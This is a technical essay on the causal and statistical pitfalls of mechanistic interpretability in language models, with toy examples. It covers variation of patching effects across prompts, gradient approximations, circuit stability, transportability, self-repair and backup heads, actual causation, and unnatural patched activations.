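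Asiaee says that all of this concerns estimation, not identification. The average recovery score raises no identification problem of its own, since each run is exact and the researcher chooses D and Π. But a narrow interval around 0.972 does not show that the 13 heads, or any other proposed explanation, capture the causal structure of interest.

### Effects that differ between prompts

Even a perfectly estimated average effect can be a poor predictor of the effect on an individual prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of patching each edge (a connection from one component to another) in GPT-2 Small on many separate inputs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often close to half its mean. They conclude that an edge's importance is a random variable, not a fixed property.

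Epidemiologists would call an effect that varies across prompts a heterogeneous effect. None of the variation is measurement error, and averaging over more prompts would not reduce it. If the effects were normally distributed with a standard deviation of half the mean, about 2% of prompts would have an effect with the opposite sign from the average.

The effects of steering vectors also differ between prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested them on Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering vectors often work on average, but Braun notes that on some inputs they do almost nothing or push the answer the wrong way, and that their reliability depends on the dataset. In these tests, they were more reliable when the differences in activations between positive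 and negative training examples all pointed in a similar direction, which researchers can check before relying on a vector.

Wu and colleagues found a similar reversal in a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one sentence. When they patched it on another sentence, it promoted singular verbs instead. A researcher who had tested only the first sentence would have had an exact result for it but drawn the wrong conclusion about the second.

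### Errors from gradient shortcuts

Exact patching is expensive because each component needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and by Méloux and colleagues' count, testing all of them on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 65 million forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass, a calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes slightly. The estimate for an activation a is

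effect ≈ (new value of a − old value of a) × gradient of g at the old value

Attribution patching is exact only if g changes at a constant rate between the two values. Suppose g = ReLU(a − 2), and patching raises a from 1 to 5. The true effect is 3, because g goes from 0 to 3. At a = 1 the gradient is 0, so attribution patching gives 0. In the other direction, from 5 to 1, the true effect is −3 and the estimate is −4.

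More prompts would not correct this error, because the approximation changes what the researcher is estimating. If every prompt were like this one, the estimate would be 0 every time, and its confidence interval would be extremely narrow but would exclude the true value.

A common improvement, called integrated gradients, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in a. If a rises steadily from 1 to 5, the gradient is 1 for three quarters of the steps, and the estimate is 4 × 3/4 = 3, which is correct. But activations do not always change steadily. If a stays at 1 for the first half of the steps and then rises steadily to 5, the gradient is 1 for only three eighths of the steps, and the estimate falls to 1.5.

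Wu and colleagues propose multiplying each step's gradient by the change in *a* during that step. The flat first half then contributes nothing, and the estimate is 3 again. They prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, this method ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while integrated gradients may not. Real networks also combine branches in other ways, so the proof does not show that the method is exact in general. In their experiments, circuits found with the new method on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as those found with integrated gradients, or more.

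Méloux and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on the same edges. The standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean with exact patching, but often larger than the mean with attribution patching. In those cases, if the estimates were normally distributed, at least 16% of them would have the opposite sign from the mean. Attribution patching can still be a sensible way to choose which edges to patch exactly.

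### How stable are circuits?

To find a circuit, researchers usually average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. This selection can magnify small errors in the averages. If the cutoff falls between two edges with average scores of 0.050 and 0.049, a slightly different set of prompts can reverse their order and change which one is included in the circuit.

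Méloux and colleagues measured the result in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, on three standard tasks. They used the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges.

| Change between searches | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, if the circuits are the same size |
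|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 72% |
| Drawing a new dataset from the same source | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

Surprisingly, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling the original prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism persists when the prompts are reworded. But the comparison may not be fair. For the Llama model without instruction training, on indirect object identification, the circuits from resampling disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 16% for those from paraphrasing. A gap that large suggests that the two tests differed in more than the type of resampling.

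Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. On a task about comparing years, two searches in the instruction-trained Llama model used different rules for averaging scores and replacing activations. One found 10 edges and the other 28, with three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs.

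Many of the circuits were tiny, which makes the index hard to interpret. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in only one edge have an index of 0.75, while GPT-2 Small scored 1.00 on verb agreement because its circuit was the same single edge every time. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average of at least 0.8, over 100 or more resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuit size should be reported alongside that average, since a single-edge circuit passes easily.

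Averaging can also merge unrelated mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for one circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a mix of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. They scored circuits by faithfulness, which is 1 if a circuit matches the full model's behaviour and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

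The mixed circuit scored well, and no one could have told from its scores that it combined two mechanisms. The researchers had mixed the tasks on purpose, but a circuit for a single task could also combine mechanisms without anyone noticing. To address this, they first group prompts with similar patterns of edge scores, then look for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proven mechanisms.

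### When does a result hold for other prompts?

Confidence intervals cover only the distribution the researcher sampled from. Applying a result to another distribution is a separate problem, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call transportability. In their main example, investigators run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

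P*(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X=x), Z=z) · P*(Z=z)

where Z is age and the asterisk marks New York. The trial supplies the effect at each age, and New York supplies the ages.

The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose a patch raises the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points on prompts with two names and 30 points on prompts with three. The average effect is 14 points in a set where 20% of prompts have three names and 26 points in a set where 80% do.

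Reweighting by the wrong variable can make the answer worse. Suppose the researcher records only length, and in the original set all the three-name prompts are long and all the two-name prompts are short. In the new set, 80% of prompts are long, but only because their author used more adjectives, and 20% have three names. Reweighting by length predicts 26 points, but the true average is 14. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point using language skills as a stand-in for age. The researcher cannot tell from the lengths alone whether reweighting by length is right, because that depends on why the two sets differ.

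Their theory therefore requires the investigator to state which mechanisms may differ. A selection diagram is an ordinary causal graph with an extra variable, S, pointing to each variable whose function or unrecorded causes may differ between the populations. Omitting S for a variable assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. An effect is transportable if the diagram, experiments and observations in the old population, and observations alone in the new one together determine the effect in the new population. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives a practical rule. Reweighting by Z works if, once Z is known and the arrows into the treatment have been removed, no open path connects S to the outcome. If S points directly to the outcome, no choice of Z can block that path.

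The network's functions are the same for both sets of prompts, so S points only to the input, and the formula is always correct if Z is the whole prompt. But the formula then needs the patch's effect on every prompt in the new set, and a researcher who has those effects can simply average them. To predict the effect on prompts nobody has run, the researcher must describe them by a few features, such as length or number of names, and assume that nothing else relevant differs between the sets. Further training would add another difficulty because it changes the functions, so S could then point to any component.

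Pearl and Bareinboim developed transportability theory for populations where no experiment is possible, but anyone with the network and some of the new prompts can repeat the patch on them. The theory therefore matters most for prompts that users have not written yet. Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure of many model edits on new prompts to unexamined assumptions about transportability. They list as an open question whether the theory can predict where an edit will work before anyone makes it.

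Experiments suggest that such predictions would be useful. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Any loss of faithfulness larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be mild, but others were severe. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. All nine pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

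Wu and colleagues looked for a circuit on each sentence separately. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible. But several templates shared a group, so if a few groups covered most of the ways people phrase a task, a few circuits could be enough, though a new template might still need a new circuit.

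Steering vectors also often fail to carry over when the prompt changes, according to 2024 work by Tan and colleagues that Braun cites. Braun trained vectors for the same behaviour on seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average.

Overlap between circuits is also a weak guide to whether they transfer. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Running each circuit on the other version's prompts separated the first two groups, but comparing edges would not have.

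## Why can an exact effect miss a cause?

Suppose a network has a unit A = ReLU(X), a backup unit C = ReLU(X − A), and the output Y = 2A + 2C. On ordinary runs with a positive input, A equals X, so C is 0 and the whole output comes from A. The table shows some interventions for X = 3.

| Run with X = 3 | A | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Set A to 0 and hold C at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
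| Set C to 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Removing A leaves the output at 6 because C rises from 0 to 3 and makes up the difference. This zero effect is exact and holds for every positive input, so there is no sampling error. Yet the output in the original run came entirely from A. A researcher who ranked units by the effect of removing them would give A a score of zero, and would give C the same score because it was already 0.

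The effect of zero is correct because the output would have been the same without A, but it would be wrong to conclude that A did not produce the output.

### Overdetermination, preemption and non-transitivity

The first question is whether the outcome would have occurred but for this event. Lawyers call this the but-for test. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that most causal methods for studying networks rely on this test and share its known weaknesses.

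An outcome is overdetermined if it has several causes at once, each enough on its own. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had not thrown, so neither throw passes a test that removes one throw at a time. The same thing happens in a network with Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q) when P and Q are both 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if we set either unit to 0, but it falls to 0 if we set both to 0.

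In preemption, one cause produces the outcome and prevents a backup from doing so. Suzy's rock now arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. In the worked example, A preempts C, and C makes up for all of the loss when A is ablated, so single ablations miss both units. Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the primary cause and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss.

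Dependence is also not always transitive. Y can depend on C, and C on A, without Y depending on A. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks, and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would have survived without the boulder too. In the worked example, removing A changes C, and changing C from 0 to 3 with A left alone raises the output from 6 to 12, but removing A has no effect on the output.

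Dependence is guaranteed to be transitive if C lies on every path from A to the output and A can bring about every possible value of C. Mueller expects few neurons or attention heads to meet these conditions because networks have many parallel paths. The whole vector of activations at the end of a layer could meet them, but it is usually too coarse to interpret.

Non-transitivity matters in practice because researchers often keep a component in a circuit only if changing it has a measurable effect on the output. Earlier researchers used features from sparse autoencoders to look for the circuit that makes Pythia 70M, a small language model, continue a numbered list with "4". Their circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature, so the circuit didn't explain how the model recognized a sequence.

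Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The circuit now had features for particular numbers in the first layer, for lists of numbers in the next, and for increasing lists in the one after that. The result suggested that the layer 3 feature mainly handles numbers rather than sequences in general. But the search also picked up features for a citation format that happened to be common in the data. Keeping every component that affects another would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping only some and using more varied prompts to filter out the incidental ones.

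By 2024, researchers had found clear examples of preemption in language models, but Mueller knew of no examples of simultaneous overdetermination in large ones. The effects of components that promote the same answer usually add up, so removing any one of them usually has some effect.

### Self-repair in language models

The best-known evidence of preemption is the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues named in 2023 after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They gave their 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts.

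For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with the total effect, which also includes the responses of later layers. In most layers and on most prompts, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would have done, though we might expect it to do at least as much because later layers build on earlier ones.

Two responses explained the difference. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. In late layers, the MLPs, which process tokens separately, normally push down the model's preferred answer, and after an ablation they pushed it down less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect predicted the response best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response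 at that layer came from MLPs pushing the answer down less.

This model had trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout could not explain why some components make up for the loss of another. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a newer explanation, in which training on hierarchically structured data tends to spread predictive power across several components, so that the rest can compensate when one is lost.

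More recent work has measured self-repair in individual attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads help write the right name in the indirect object task ("Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John). Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their normal outputs with the name movers removed lowered the preference by another 0.57 logits.

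To find backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that a backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on these could distinguish them. Their method requires the researcher to know the primary heads already.

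Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that a backup switches on when a component fails. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than deleting the neurons. A backup triggered by failure would do nothing at first and then jump. But of 81 later directions, 68 changed their contribution roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. The paper calls these 52 counterweights. On this account, they already act in ordinary runs, and ablation merely weakens what they oppose.

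In a network with Y = 4A − 2D and D = A, D is a simple counterweight to A. When X = 3, A contributes 12 and D contributes −6, so the output is 6. Removing A also removes D's −6, so the output falls by 6 rather than 12, even though no other unit has taken over. A linear response doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because C in the worked example also rises linearly as A falls from 3 to 0. They differ in the ordinary run, where D contributes −6 and C contributes nothing.

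Both backup heads and counterweights seem to exist. When *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, backup heads contributed more and more, while heads that suppress copying did so less and less, until almost no suppression was left. The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues comes mainly from one task, although seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 Small's name circuit also behaved as counterweights.

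Self-repair is not universal either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models used to distinguish living from non-living things, then repeated the search. It found no compact circuit that could replace them, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

### Removing an activation and restoring it

Removing a component from the clean run tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Each test can find causes that the other misses.

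In the table, P and Q are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. For the backup network, X is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Network and unit | Clean output | Output after removing the unit | Corrupted output | Output after restoring the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = P AND Q, unit P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = P OR Q, unit P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup network, unit A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
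| Backup network, unit C | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only removal reveals P in the AND network, and only restoration reveals it in the OR network. Restoration also reveals A in the backup network. Neither test reveals C, which is 0 in both runs.

Mueller, building on work by Heimersheim and Nanda, recommends counting a component as a cause if either test shows an effect. Mueller also suggests putting high activations into inactive components. This would reveal C, since setting it to 3 in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 6. But C is 0 on every ordinary run, and setting a component to a value that no input produces can activate pathways the network never normally uses.

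Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the gap between the two tests. They call it the interaction:

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(restored) − Y(removed) + Y(corrupted)

The effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction. For A, the interaction is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6, so restoring A has an effect of 6 but removing it has an effect of 0. For P, the interaction is +1 in the AND network and −1 in the OR network.

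In a real model, the interaction can be almost as large as the effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's name movers, it added 2.58 logits to the right answer, but removing it took away only 0.29. The head ranked first of 144 on one test and twelfth on the other.

Nine other heads, which help the model detect repeated names, showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 for removal, but only one did for restoration. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so a restored head lacked the other input it needed, just as restoring P in the AND network has no effect while Q is still 0.

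How much the choice of test matters depends on the prompts. In a verb agreement task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, the two rankings of heads were nearly identical (correlation 0.996). In GPT-2 Medium, on the name task, where the prompts were altered more heavily, the correlation was 0.15.

### Actual causes

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair the but-for test so that it gives sensible answers about Suzy and Billy. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

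1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The second condition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would depend on it only if Suzy had not thrown, and the definition lets us hold variables only at their actual values.

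In the worked example, suppose the outcome is that Y is at least 6. Removing A does not prevent this outcome if C is free to respond, but it lowers Y to 0 if we hold C at its actual value of 0. A = 3 is therefore an actual cause. C = 0 is not, because C cannot be negative and raising it only raises Y. If we had defined the outcome as Y being exactly 6, C = 0 would also be a cause, since C = 3 would have made Y 12. The researcher therefore has to specify the outcome precisely.

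The definition gives a different result for overdetermination. In the OR network, P is not a cause by itself, because the output stays at 1 without P when Q is held at 1. P and Q together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

McGrath and colleagues suggested this framework for the Hydra effect in 2023, and *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applies it to attention heads. They patched sets of heads while pinning some later heads at their normal values, then averaged the effects over many choices of sets. Without pinning, the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small's name circuit wrongly scored higher than the primary ones, at 0.74 to 0.14. With pinning, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

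They also trained a program to find circuits by searching for sets of heads that matter together. With one configuration per model, removing the program's circuits disrupted tasks about as much as removing heads chosen by exact single-head patching (average scores of 0.65 and 0.64). Pinning every eligible later head made the circuits worse in GPT-2 Small and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and had mixed effects in a Qwen model. So although pinning corrected the ranking in a circuit that people already understood, it has not yet made unknown circuits much easier to find.

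*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) computes actual causes exactly, but only among a network's inputs. Each input is a yes-or-no feature, and a separate causal model describes how the features affect one another. In the paper's example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. One actual cause is the applicant's high expenses, because changing them lowers the score to 0.41. Another is negative cash flow, but only if we hold unsecured exposure fixed. Otherwise the exposure changes too and hides the effect, as C did in the worked example.

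Their algorithm rules out whole groups of possibilities at once. With a limit of three minutes per case, it found every minimal cause in all test cases with up to 28 features, while checking the possibilities one by one worked only up to 20. With 34 features, every case ran out of time. Of the completed cases, 69% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that stops at the first will often miss others. The running time depended little on the size of the network and mainly on the number of variables that might be causes. A study of activations would have far more than 34 such variables.

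### Too many combinations

The search is hard because each variable can be part of the proposed cause, held fixed, or left free to respond, which gives about 3ⁿ possibilities for n variables. That is about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 features and 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Bleher gives the same formula for the number of possible causal links between separate groups of neurons.

Even the simpler question of which sets of heads matter when removed together would take too long to answer by testing every set. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, which a researcher could test, but it has about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total. At a billion runs per second, testing them all on a single prompt would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years, even with only one replacement value per head.

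The effect of ablating a small set of components does not always predict the effect of ablating a larger one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's name circuit, the model's preference for the right name fell by 4.75 logits. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise this preference while the circuit is working, since ablating them alone reduces it by 1.44 logits, but they lower it once the circuit is gone.

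Heads also don't always behave as their labels suggest. Of the eight heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found three that had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. A fourth head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the name movers were removed. A fifth normally hurt performance but helped when they were removed. Removing heads one at a time did not reveal any of these patterns.

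Joint tests would be unnecessary if the rest of the network only added up the contributions of its components, because the effect of removing a set of components would be the sum of their separate effects. Some networks compiled from written programs come close to this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers of this kind and found practically no interaction throughout 99 of them. Researchers use such networks to check whether their methods find the right circuit, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained language model.

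Researchers can narrow the search in a trained model by guessing which heads do similar jobs and removing them together, which is how they first found the backup name movers, but this depends on a good guess. Anyone with the weights can find out in one run how a chosen set of changes would affect the model's output on a chosen prompt. They cannot try every set, though, and may never try the one that would reveal a backup.

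### Removing every transistor from a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that people already understand completely. They simulated the processor and its 3,510 transistors running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by removing each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still started.

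Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two games. Jonas and Kording point out that it would be badly misleading to call a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game.

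These results were all exact, with no confounding, noise or missing data, but they did not reveal how the processor was organized. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter could include some that these games never use and others that the rest of the chip can compensate for losing. Removing one transistor at a time cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

The experiment is weaker evidence against interventions in general. Jonas and Kording removed transistors only one at a time, and whether a game starts is a very crude measure of what a processor does. They also did not copy values from one run into another, as activation patching does. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors added two numbers could test this by changing one number and checking whether the sum changed by the right amount. Coming up with that hypothesis is difficult, and a list of which transistors stop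 which games offers little help.

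## What if no input would produce the patched activation?

In the toy network with A = B = ReLU(X) and Y = 2A, A equals B on every ordinary run, so if we plot A against B, all the runs fall on one diagonal line. Patching A to 1 in the run with X = 3 gives A = 1 and B = 3, which is off that line. We can still compute the output exactly (it is 2), but no input would put the network in this state.

In larger networks, too, most points in activation space correspond to no input. One of Bleher's networks has two inputs and eight hidden neurons, so its natural activations form at most a two-dimensional sheet in an eight-dimensional space, folded wherever a ReLU switches on or off. A language model has finitely many input token strings of any given length, so its natural activations are separate points. Almost any patch to part of a run will produce an activation that is not one of them. In practice,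 researchers ask whether a patched activation resembles the natural ones.

Replacing the whole residual stream avoids the problem. If we overwrite it after one layer, at every token, with its values from another prompt, the rest of the computation repeats the run on that prompt. But then we learn nothing that we couldn't have learned by running that prompt. Patches are informative because they mix two runs, and the same mixing creates unnatural combinations.

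Epidemiologists face a similar gap when positivity fails, but they cannot observe the missing cases. A researcher studying a network can run them, but the result, though exact, may reveal little about how the network normally operates.

### Overwriting the activation or changing the input

The question "What if this activation had been different?" can mean two things. Suppose a network has input X and three units, A = X, B = A + 1 and C = A + B − 1. The table shows two ways to make B equal 3 when the original input was 1.

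| Run | X | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Overwrite B with 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Change the input until B is 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, call the first kind of change interventional and the second backtracking. They point out that in a deterministic world, an event could have been different only if the laws or the starting conditions had been different. An interventional counterfactual keeps the input and breaks one law, here the equation for B, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and attributes the change to a different input.

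Patching B to 3 while holding A fixed shows the effect of an intervention, which is that C rises by 1. It does not show the value of C when an input normally produces B = 3, which is 4. Someone who used the patch to predict how the network behaves on such inputs would get the wrong value for C, even if they calculated the patch's effect correctly.

Backtracking questions often have several answers. In the original version of this example, the constants 1 and −1 are also exogenous variables and could have been different. B could then be 3 because X was 2, because the first constant was 2, or because both were 1.5. With the other constant unchanged, C would be 4, 3 or 3.5 respectively. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prefer small changes to the starting conditions, but someone still has to decide how to measure the size of a change. A backtracking question can also have no answer. In the three-unit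 network, for example, no input gives both A = 1 and B = 3.

The choice of reading can change what counts as a cause. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, Billy's throw is not a cause under Halpern's definition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that it becomes one if, in the closest situation where Billy does not throw, Suzy does not throw either. Backtracking is useful for diagnosing what must have been different earlier, but it is a poor way to find out what effect Billy's rock had.

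Overwriting also requires choosing a replacement value, and the choice affects the result. If X can be 1, 2 or 3, B has an average of 3. In the run with X = 1, replacing B with 0, with that average, or with 4 from another run makes C equal to 0, 3 or 4, respectively. B takes the values 3 and 4 on some inputs, but never when A = 1.

### Can an ablation stay among natural activations?

Bleher's coherent counterfactual ablation applies the backtracking reading by changing the input to lower neurons. Many input changes might switch off a group of neurons, so Bleher needs a rule for choosing one. At each step, the method finds the smallest change in the input that lowers all the active neurons in the group at the same rate, or as nearly as possible. It moves the input slightly in that direction, recomputes the activations, and repeats until the group reaches zero. If another neuron has changed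 consistently across a set of 128 inputs, the method records a link from the group to that neuron.

Bleher tested this on small networks that sort points in a square into four quadrants. In one hand-built network, one neuron equals x when x is positive, another equals y when y is positive, and a third, for the upper-right quadrant, adds them. At the point (2, 2), the three neurons have values 2, 2 and 4. Overwriting the third with 0 would give 2, 2 and 0, which no input produces. Bleher's method instead moves the input along the diagonal to (0, 0), where all three neurons are 0.

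The method recovered much of the design. In this network it found the same pattern of ten links for every quadrant, as the network's symmetry requires, and the strong two-way links mentioned earlier joined each quadrant neuron to its two coordinate neurons. Standard circuit-finding methods, which patch connections or estimate the effect of patching them, could have found between a third and a half of the links in the hand-built networks, and in 26 of 32 comparisons they found all of those. But Bleher's method did not detect that the quadrant neuron combines x and y like an AND gate. It tests two neurons jointly only if it has already linked them, and it did not link x and y because x can change without y.

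A more troubling result is that untrained networks sometimes produced larger structures than trained ones. Bleher measured the size of each structure by counting its neurons, links and joint links. For the architecture with eight hidden neurons, a trained network's structures ranged in size from 24 to 220, depending on the quadrant. Three networks with random weights, tested on the same inputs, produced structures ranging from 8 to 419, and in five of twelve cases the untrained structure was larger than the trained one. For the other architecture, all twelve untrained structures were smaller, although the largest came close (327 against 346). The untrained networks classified points no better than chance. Bleher concludes that the size of a structure does not show that the network learned it. One likely reason is that when two inputs drive seven or eight neurons, many of the neurons have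 to move together whatever the weights are.

Patching in only attainable activations also makes some effects impossible to separate. In the toy network, A = B on every input, so separating the two neurons' effects requires setting them to different values. An unattainable activation is therefore not a defect in itself, and whether it gives misleading results depends on how the rest of the network responds to it.

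### Harmless and harmful departures

Patching single neurons will eventually produce unnatural activations in almost any network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The only shape that avoids this is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also examined three methods that researchers use on real models, including patching with the average difference between two classes and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced activations that differed measurably from the natural ones.

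A departure is harmless for many purposes if later computation ignores it. For example, if the output is A + B, raising A by 1 and lowering B by 1 changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

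ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), ReLU(h₂ − 0.5), ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activation vectors. To turn class B into class A, the researchers add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Case | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
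| Class A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the answer "class A", but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Its success is therefore no evidence of how the network normally produces that answer.

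A hidden pathway can also stay inactive in some contexts and change the output in others. In an extended version of the example, the patched network still outputs "class A" in some contexts but switches to a third class once another variable rises above 0.75. No natural run would output that third class while the variable was below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts where the variable stayed at or below 0.75 would miss the change.

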